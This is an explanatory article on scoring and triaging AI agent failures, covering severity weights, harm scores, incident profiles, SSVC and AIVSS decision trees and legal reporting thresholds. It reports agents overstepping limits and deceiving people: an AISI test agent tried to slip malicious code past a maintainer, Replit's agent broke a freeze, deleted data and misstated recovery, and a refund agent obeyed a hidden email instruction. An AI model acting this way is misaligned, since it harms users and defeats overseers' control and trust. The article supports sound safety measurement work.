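Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score. They argue that averaging it with the other measures would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. This is a good decision, but their safety score has the same weakness. That agent would score 0.99, the same as one with four low-severity violations in 100 tasks. However, they publish the share of tasks without violations and the harm score separately, and they want any decline in safety treated as a hard limit.

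### Two agents, two sets of weights

An invented comparison shows how much the weights matter. Agents A and B each complete 100 tasks. Agent A commits eight medium violations, and agent B commits three high and one low, each in a different task.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 8 medium | 3 high, 1 low |
| Total with weights 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 4.0 | 3.25 |
| Safety score | 0.960 | 0.968 |
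| Harm score | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Total with weights 0.01, 0.1 and 1 | 0.8 | 3.01 |
| Safety score with those weights | 0.992 | 0.970 |

With the Princeton weights, agent A has the larger total and looks less safe. If each level is ten times as bad as the one below it, agent B looks much worse. Both sets of weights keep the order of low, medium and high. The harm score already ranks agent B lower, since it depends only on how bad the violations are, not how many there are.

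A difference much smaller than tenfold is enough to reverse the order. If a low violation counts half as much as a medium one, agent B is worse whenever a medium violation counts less than 40% as much as a high one. The Princeton weights set that figure at 50%, so a fairly small change in them would reverse the ranking.

Some comparisons are safe from this problem. Call the three weights l, m and h. Then the total is

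l × (tasks at low or worse) + (m − l) × (tasks at medium or worse) + (h − m) × (tasks at high).

Because the weights rise with severity, all three multipliers are positive. An agent with more tasks than another in each of the three groups is therefore worse, whatever the exact weights are. Agent A has 8, 8 and 0 tasks in the groups, and agent B has 4, 3 and 3. A has more in the first two groups and B has more in the third, so which agent is worse depends on the weights.

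Neither set of weights is always correct, because the right weights depend on what the levels stand for. If medium means the shop's €80 double payment and high means a €20,000 fraud, one high violation should count as much as 250 medium ones, not two. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics is subjective and describe the framework as a starting point. Simple, published weights are better than hidden ones because anyone with the counts can substitute their own.

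### What the tested agents scored

Rabanser and colleagues report that the newest models break the rules of τ-bench, the simulated airline desk, far less often than older ones. They checked for unauthorised booking changes, wrong charges or refunds, skipped identity checks and giving in to customers who wanted policy exceptions. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. They conclude that most violations were low to moderate in severity, and that severe ones were rare but remain a serious obstacle to deployment. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the group's results, also reports that high-severity violations persist despite the lower rates.

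The website's figures on severity are less reassuring. Among the top eleven agents listed in Princeton's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, harm scores run from 0.25 to 0.50, so the average violation was of medium weight or worse for every agent. The website covers 13 agents and the paper 15, so their results may not be exactly the same.

The next table compares two agents from that list with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and smaller Anthropic model whose results appear in Princeton's *Claude 3.5 Haiku*. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

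| Agent | Share with a violation | Average weight | Safety score | Possible share with a high violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third for safety | 3% | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.5% to 2% |
| Ninth for safety | 18% | 0.54 | 0.90 | 1.4% to 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 33% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 5% to 15% |

The third agent rarely breaks a rule, but its violations are usually severe. The ninth breaks rules six times as often, though its violations are milder on average. The third agent gets a clearly better safety score, and for most purposes that ranking is probably right.

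However, the averages don't show which agent commits more high-severity violations. An average weight of 0.54 could come from 92% medium and 8% high violations, or from 61% low and 39% high. The ninth agent probably commits more of the high ones, but it could commit slightly fewer. A company mainly worried about rare disasters would need the number of violations at each severity level.

The harm score is also based on very few cases when an agent behaves well. The τ-bench results come from 26 tasks run five times each, or 130 attempts, so a 3% violation rate means about four attempts with violations. One more high-severity violation would lower that agent's harm score from 0.25 to 0.20.

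The problem is worse on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. Princeton's *Safety on GAIA* gives eight agents a compliance score that rounds to 1.00, so each committed violations in at most four of its 825 attempts. Yet their harm scores range from 0.50 to 1.00. An agent at 0.50 may have committed only one medium violation in the whole test, so a ranking by harm score would largely reflect chance.

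### Counts and shares

The simplest sound alternative is to publish the number of violations at each level, along with the number of tasks. Counting is valid on any scale, and readers can apply their own weights. Pan and colleagues similarly want AI benchmarks to report severity and extreme cases instead of means.

However, counts at each severity level often don't show which agent did better overall. Agents A and B can't be ranked until someone decides how many medium violations equal a high one. A manager who wants a single figure may find this unsatisfying, but a weighted score depends on the same decision and only makes it harder to see.

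Counts of severe events are also small. Agent A had no high violations in 100 tasks, but its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%, the rate observed for agent B. If the two agents were equally prone to high violations, all three violations would still fall on the same agent about a quarter of the time. Telling the agents apart would take several hundred more tasks.

A company that needs one number can use the share of tasks with a violation at or above a chosen severity level. For example, it might set a limit of one high violation per 1,000 tasks, which is easy to check. This measure uses only the order of the levels, but the choice of level can change which agent looks better. For violations of medium severity or worse, agent A's share is 8% and agent B's is 3%. For high violations alone, the shares are 0% and 3%. A company should therefore choose the level before it sees the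 results, or publish the share at every level.

### Levels as orders of magnitude

Companies can also define levels so that the distances between them mean something. In a scheme based on orders of magnitude, each level covers losses about ten times as large as the level below:

| Level | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | €10 to €99 |
| 2 | €100 to €999 |
| 3 | €1,000 to €9,999 |
| 4 | €10,000 to €99,999 |

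The €80 double payment is a level 1 and the €20,000 fraud is a level 4. Reviewers need only the rough size of the loss, which is often all they have in the first hour. The levels are now nearly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of two levels means roughly a hundredfold difference in loss.

Even so, averaging the levels would be a mistake for most purposes. One loss of €80 and one of €20,000 have an average level of 2.5, which corresponds to a typical loss of around €1,000, but their actual average is €10,040. The company has to convert the levels back into euros before comparing totals.

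The conversion is rough. If low, medium and high in the two-agent example correspond to levels 1, 2 and 3, agent A's eight medium violations cost between €800 and €7,992, and agent B's four cost between €3,010 and €30,096. Agent B is probably worse, but the ranges overlap. Someone also has to decide which level a privacy breach belongs to, and reviewers may disagree about that as much as they do about "major" and "minor".

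### Money and hours

Direct estimates of loss can be ranked, added, averaged and multiplied. The shop's double payments cost about €1,600 a month, and hidden instructions cost about €4,000 a month before the extra check was added. Because both figures are in euros, the shop can add them, compare them with the €500 a month that a safeguard might cost, and multiply a loss by its probability.

Estimating a loss takes more work than assigning a severity level, and many estimates would be guesses. An engineer may write €50,000 for a deleted database when they know only that the loss is between €5,000 and €500,000. Writing down the range avoids false precision and takes little extra time. When the loss is mainly repair work, hours are often easier to estimate than money, and staff can later record the actual hours and compare them with the estimate.

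An average over a few months can also easily miss rare, large losses, so the company needs the individual losses as well as the average. For the worst cases, it has to rely on judgement about what could happen.

Some harms have no obvious price. A shop can read the cost of a double refund from its bank statement, but a figure in euros for Meta's two-hour exposure of internal data would depend mostly on whom the company asked. The number of people whose data was exposed and the length of the exposure would be more informative. Both are measured on ratio scales, so Meta could compare them with the same measures for a later exposure without deciding what privacy is worth.

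## Profiles, decision trees and legal thresholds instead of one score

A profile keeps several facts about a failure separate. For example, an incident record can list the number of people exposed at Meta and the length of the exposure without combining them. A decision tree turns answers about a failure directly into an action, such as repairing it this week, without a score. A legal threshold depends only on whether a listed outcome, such as a death, occurred.

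### Harm done, possible harm and conduct

A profile of an agent's failure needs at least three entries: the harm the failure caused people, the harm it could plausibly have caused them, and the agent's conduct, meaning how its actions compare with its instructions and permissions.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026), an agent under test tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and the project's maintainer rejected it. The event is close to zero on a scale of harm done, because AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it belongs near the top of a scale of conduct, because the agent went far beyond the scope of its test and tried to deceive a real person without being told to.

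The case for the low grade is that a harm scale should record what happened. If a company counts rejected code as a successful attack, nobody can tell from its figures how often people were hurt. AISI also ran the test with open internet access and the developers' safety filters off, so the event shows little about how often similar events happen in ordinary use.

The argument for the high grade is that the maintainer, not the agent, was responsible for the good outcome. AISI observes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. With a careless reviewer, the same conduct would have done more harm, so the conduct is a better guide than the harm to what the agent might do elsewhere. AISI calls the event a "serious incident", and the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes AISI as saying it had never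 seen "deception of this severity" aimed, unprompted, at a real person. "Severity" here describes what the agent did, whereas on a SEV scale it describes the damage.

Both grades are right, and a compromise of "medium" would misstate the harm and the conduct. The table gives profiles of this event and the earlier cases.

| Event | Harm done | Possible harm | Agent's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refund agent pays twice | €80 | €80 | A mistake within its authority |
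| The payment provider rejects the second refund | None | €80 | The same mistake |
| A fraudster tests the hidden instruction | €5 | About €20,000 | Obeyed an outsider |
| Bad forum advice at Meta | Internal data open for almost two hours, no known misuse | Someone copies or publishes the data | Posted a wrong answer without approval |
| The Replit deletion | Records missing for about a day | Permanent loss | Broke an explicit freeze and made a false claim about recovery |
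| The rejected code | None found | Malicious code reaches the project's users | Left the scope of its test and tried to deceive someone |

The profile doesn't rank these events. The exposure at Meta probably did more harm than the Replit deletion, but Replit's agent behaved worse. A company that has to put one event first must weigh the profile's entries against each other, just as it would weigh counts at different severity levels.

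### Near misses

The second and last rows of the table describe near misses. A scale that measures harm done gives them the same grade as an uneventful day, so a company that uses only such a scale will learn from them late, if at all.

How reassuring a near miss is depends on what prevented the harm. The payment provider rejects every duplicate that carries the same reference, so a blocked duplicate payment is evidence that a control works. The maintainer's refusal is less reassuring, because another reviewer might have accepted the code. If the agent happened to pick an empty database, only luck prevented the harm. A fourth entry, "what stopped it", would take a responder a few seconds to fill in.

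Possible harm is the hardest entry to fill in consistently. One way to narrow the answers is to have reviewers assume that the last safeguard failed and everything else stayed the same, including the agent's permissions that day. For the duplicate refund, the possible harm is then €80. For the rejected code, the reviewer assumes that the project accepted it and can estimate how many people use the project. Reviewers can still disagree when several safeguards worked at once.

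Reviewers can check conduct more easily if the entry lists actions rather than motives. Logs can show that an agent acted outside its authorised scope, but AISI cannot say for certain when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. Reviewers would therefore have to guess at motives if a conduct scale had a level for "deliberate deception". A level for "gave a person false information while trying to get approval" would describe conduct that is still grave but close to observable.

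### SSVC: five questions and four actions

Somebody still has to decide what to do about each event. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University, is a set of decision trees for choosing a response to security vulnerabilities. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses its own version, which it explains in a short guide (CISA, 2022). The table applies the questions from CISA's version to the hidden instruction in the refund agent's email.

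| Question | Possible answers | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation: are attackers using the flaw? | None, Public PoC, Active | Public PoC (proof of concept), since the method is well known |
| Automatable: can attackers reliably automate the attack? | No, Yes | Yes, since a program can send the emails |
| Technical impact: how much control do they gain? | Partial, Total | Partial, or Total if the agent obeys any instruction |
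| Mission prevalence: do essential functions depend on the component? | Minimal, Support, Essential | Support |
| Public well-being: how badly could people suffer? | Minimal, Material, Irreversible | Minimal |

CISA wrote the last two questions for governments and critical infrastructure, so a shop has to substitute its own essential functions. The tree merges the two answers into a single value of Low, Medium or High, which is Medium here. It then leads to one of four decisions:

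- Track: repair the flaw on the normal schedule.
- Track*: keep the same schedule but watch more closely for changes.
- Attend: involve supervisors and repair it sooner than normal.
- Act: involve the organisation's leaders and repair it as soon as possible.

The hidden instruction is rated Track if its technical impact is Partial and Track* if the impact is Total. Two reviewers who disagree about the impact would therefore still repair the flaw on the same schedule. Now suppose a fraudster tries the trick with a €5 refund, and the shop changes the first answer to Active. The decision becomes Attend, or Act if the impact is Total. The €5 loss is trivial on a harm scale, but it is strong evidence that someone is about to steal more. The CVSS Base score would be 8.7 both before and after the attempt.

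The tree has 36 combinations of answers. Half lead to Track and only four to Act, and all four require active exploitation. That is sensible for an agency that has to choose among thousands of flaws in other people's software, but a shop with one agent and one known flaw would be unwise to wait for a theft before fixing it.

CISA doesn't allow "unknown" as an answer. Its analysts choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events, which requires reliable historical evidence, according to the guide. Companies rarely have such evidence about a new agent.

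Like CVSS, SSVC assumes an attacker. For the Replit deletion, the answers are that nobody was exploiting anything and there was no attack to automate. Even if the impact is rated Total and the database essential, the result is Track*, so a company that followed the tree would have left the agent's access to live data in place until the next routine update.

### Whether SSVC's raters agree

CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* describes a test of SSVC's first version. Six analysts each judged nine vulnerabilities twice, once as the supplier who writes the fix and once as the deployer who installs it. They worked from the same information sheets, then met to discuss their differences and could change their answers. The table gives Fleiss' kappa for the answers after this discussion.

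| Judgement | Fleiss' κ |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.81 |
| Technical impact | 0.68 |
| Exposure of the system to attack | 0.48 |
| Mission impact | 0.15 |
| Safety impact | 0.12 |
| Final decision as deployer | 0.30 |
| Final decision as supplier | 0.23 |

Analysts agreed closely on whether attackers were using a flaw, which they can look up, and very little on how much harm it could do. Much of that disagreement carried over into the final decisions. The conditions mostly favoured agreement, since five of the six analysts had helped to write the system. But the kappa is unweighted, so it counts small disagreements the same as large ones, and on safety no two analysts were more than two steps apart out of a possible four.

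CERT/CC calls the results encouraging but not conclusive. It made about ten changes in response and did not repeat the test, and CISA's tree uses somewhat different questions, so these figures don't establish how reliable SSVC is today. They do suggest that a tree is not automatically more consistent than a score.

One of the nine flaws let an attacker trigger a dose from an insulin pump. CERT/CC thinks the analysts probably disagreed about safety because the information sheet was inadequate. For example, the sheet didn't establish whether a hospital could tell that its pumps were misbehaving. Reviewers of an agent's mistake will have the same problem if nobody records which checks were running.

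The pump also shows an advantage of a decision tree over a score. Its flaw had a CVSS score of 5.3, while a flaw in a finance application scored 8.8. SSVC moved the pump ahead of its normal repair schedule and left the finance application on its normal schedule, because the tree takes safety and current exploitation into account.

A decision tree loses detail when it reduces many combinations of answers to a few outcomes. CERT/CC reports that the first deployer tree had 225 combinations for only four outcomes, an average of about 56 each. Analysts were collecting evidence for distinctions that made no difference to the decision. An outcome also has meaning only for the organisation that reached it. CERT/CC expects other coordinators to use different inputs and reach different decisions (*What is SSVC?*), so a count of "Act" decisions can't show whether one company's agents are safer than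 another's.

### The draft tree for agents

CERT/CC has drafted a decision table to go with AIVSS, OWASP's score for agents. CERT/CC's *AIVSS* has three questions:

- Exploitation has the same three answers as in CISA's tree.
- Agentic impact level sorts the agent itself into Copilot, which humans oversee closely, Specialist, which is largely independent in one field, or Prime Mover, which has broad autonomy and can direct other systems.
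- Systemic impact describes the systems the agent can affect, as Contained, Significant or Critical.

Each of the 27 combinations leads to Defer, Scheduled, Out-of-Cycle (ahead of the normal schedule) or Immediate. Unlike CISA's tree, the table can require immediate repair before any attack if a Prime Mover can affect critical systems.

Reviewers can disagree on some inputs to such a table and still reach the same level, as the refund agent shows. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* derives an agent's level from its power to act, its exposure to a changing environment and its predictability. One reviewer might call the refund agent's power "capable" and another "high leverage", and they might also disagree on whether its environment is "isolated" or "connected". If both call its predictability "uncertain", the agent is a Specialist under every combination of these ratings. The hidden instruction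 is then Out-of-Cycle if the systemic impact is Significant, and Immediate once someone exploits it.

However, the consistency comes partly from a wide middle category. Sixteen of the 27 possible agent descriptions are Specialists, some with tightly constrained powers and others with extensive ones. CERT/CC also recommends assessing the level for the whole system rather than for each flaw, so two flaws in one agent share a level. If their systemic impact is also the same, their assessments can differ only in whether attackers have a method of exploiting them or are using one.

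The draft is far from finished. A contributor to CERT/CC's public code repository, ahouseholder (2025), in *[WIP] AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft*, proposed it in November 2025 with twelve traits, including an agent's potential to deceive. A single table covering all twelve would need more than half a million rows, so the draft uses several smaller tables. In January 2026 the introduction to the main table was still just a note to write it, and in June the proposal was still an unmerged draft. OWASP released its version 0.8 between those two dates, and the table of contents lists the numerical score but no decision tree.

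### A tree for accidents

A company could write its own tree for failures without an attacker. For the refund shop, three questions might be enough:

1. Could the agent do this again before someone repairs the cause? If not, review it within the week.
2. If so, could a repeat do harm that staff can't undo? If it could, remove the permission now.
3. If staff could undo it, did the agent exceed its authority? If it did, require human approval for that action from today. Otherwise, repair the cause on the normal schedule.

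A double payment goes to the normal schedule, because the shop can ask for its €80 back. The Replit deletion leads to removing the agent's write access while everyone believes the data can't be recovered, and to requiring human approval once the rollback has worked. The bad advice at Meta leads to removing the agent's ability to post, because staff have already seen the data and that can't be undone.

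The decision about the agent depends on possible harm and the agent's conduct, so none of the three questions covers how much harm the event actually did. That figure is for customers, accountants and the yearly review. Nobody has tested this tree, and CERT/CC's analysts disagreed when answering questions like its second one. A company that tries the tree should write down which harms count as impossible to undo.

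### Two legal thresholds

Lawmakers need only identify the events that a company must report. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several outcomes. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a "critical safety incident" for frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

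| | EU "serious incident" | California "critical safety incident" |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | A death or serious harm to someone's health | Death or injury resulting from loss of control of the model, or from someone stealing, altering or gaining access to its weights without authority |
| Wider damage | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property or the environment | Harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack without human oversight, on a scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage |
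| Rights | A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Not listed |
| Conduct without harm | Not listed | Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |
| Usual deadline for reporting | 15 days | 15 days |

The deception clause in SB 53 is the only entry in either column that an agent can meet without hurting anyone. The clause excludes behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

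California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's general reporting duty applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, but it has little practical effect yet because the EU has postponed the main rules for these systems. A separate duty has applied to providers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025.

The Meta incident may meet the European definition. An employee changed the permissions, but the definition's word "indirectly" covers advice that a person acts on. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so exposing European users' data to unauthorised staff could count as a breach. Meta would probably not have to report the incident under the AI Act, though, because an assistant that answers engineers' questions is unlikely to be a high-risk system. The incident doesn't meet California's definition, since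 nobody died or was injured, the damage was far from catastrophic, and there is no sign that the agent tried to deceive its developer.

The Replit deletion probably meets neither definition. A day without business contacts is not serious harm to property, although a permanent loss would raise the question of whether data is property. The agent made a false claim about recovery, but to a customer rather than the developer, and the claim didn't subvert the developer's monitoring or point to a catastrophe. The deletion also happened in July 2025, before either law's reporting duties began.

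The rejected code also falls outside both definitions. It did no known harm, and the agent aimed its deception at the maintainer of someone else's project, whereas SB 53 covers deception of the model's own developer. A register built on either threshold would therefore omit the event with the worst conduct in the profiles.

Legal thresholds are applied more consistently when the outcome is easy to establish. Two officials will rarely disagree about whether someone died, though they may disagree about whether an agent caused it. "Serious harm to property" and "materially" greater risk are as open to interpretation as "major" on a SEV scale. Thresholds also discard nearly all the detail, because a typo and a near-catastrophe both count as "not reportable". This is acceptable for a reporting duty, since companies shouldn't have to report every mistake, but it makes thresholds a poor basis for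 learning from near misses. A company can add a yes-or-no entry for "legally reportable" to its profile and keep the other entries.

### Counting tasks and tool calls

Profiles, decisions and legal reports each describe a single event, so comparing failure rates also requires knowing how many tasks each model carried out. Under SB 53, developers report the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, but not the number of tasks. A developer that files three reports may therefore have a more dangerous model than one that files a single report, or its model may just have been used more.

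AISI's figures are more useful because they include the number of test runs. The institute found 17 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The run counts are too close to explain the gap.

Most of the 17 actions came from one sustained line of activity, so they are not independent events. Counting runs with at least one such action is safer, and gives nine of 43 for Mythos 5 (21%) and one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). Even these runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind. The other five models had no such actions in a total of 44 runs, about nine each, which is too few to show that any of them is safe.

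The choice of denominator can also reverse a comparison. In an invented example, two agents each complete 1,000 tasks:

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per task | 10 | 50 |
| Violations | 5 | 10 |
| Violations per 1,000 tasks | 5 | 10 |
| Violations per 10,000 tool calls | 5 | 2 |

Agent D is worse per task but better per tool call. A customer who hands over a task cares about the per-task rate, while an engineer deciding how many calls to allow before a human check needs the per-call rate. If only some calls, such as payments, can do damage, the number of those calls is a better denominator than tasks or total tool calls, so a company should log all three counts.

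Where nobody has recorded the exposure, Pan and colleagues use incident narratives only to sort causes, not to calculate rates. They want public registries to publish the number of systems in use and the task-hours or tool calls behind the reports.

An exposure count doesn't correct for events that nobody noticed. AISI's security team found the unsanctioned activity through general monitoring after it had happened, and the institute is now checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour. A company that improves its monitoring will record more near misses per 1,000 tasks even if its agents behave as before. It should note the date of the change beside the counts, and compare rates across that date only for harms it would have noticed without the improvement, such as a payment missing from the bank statement.
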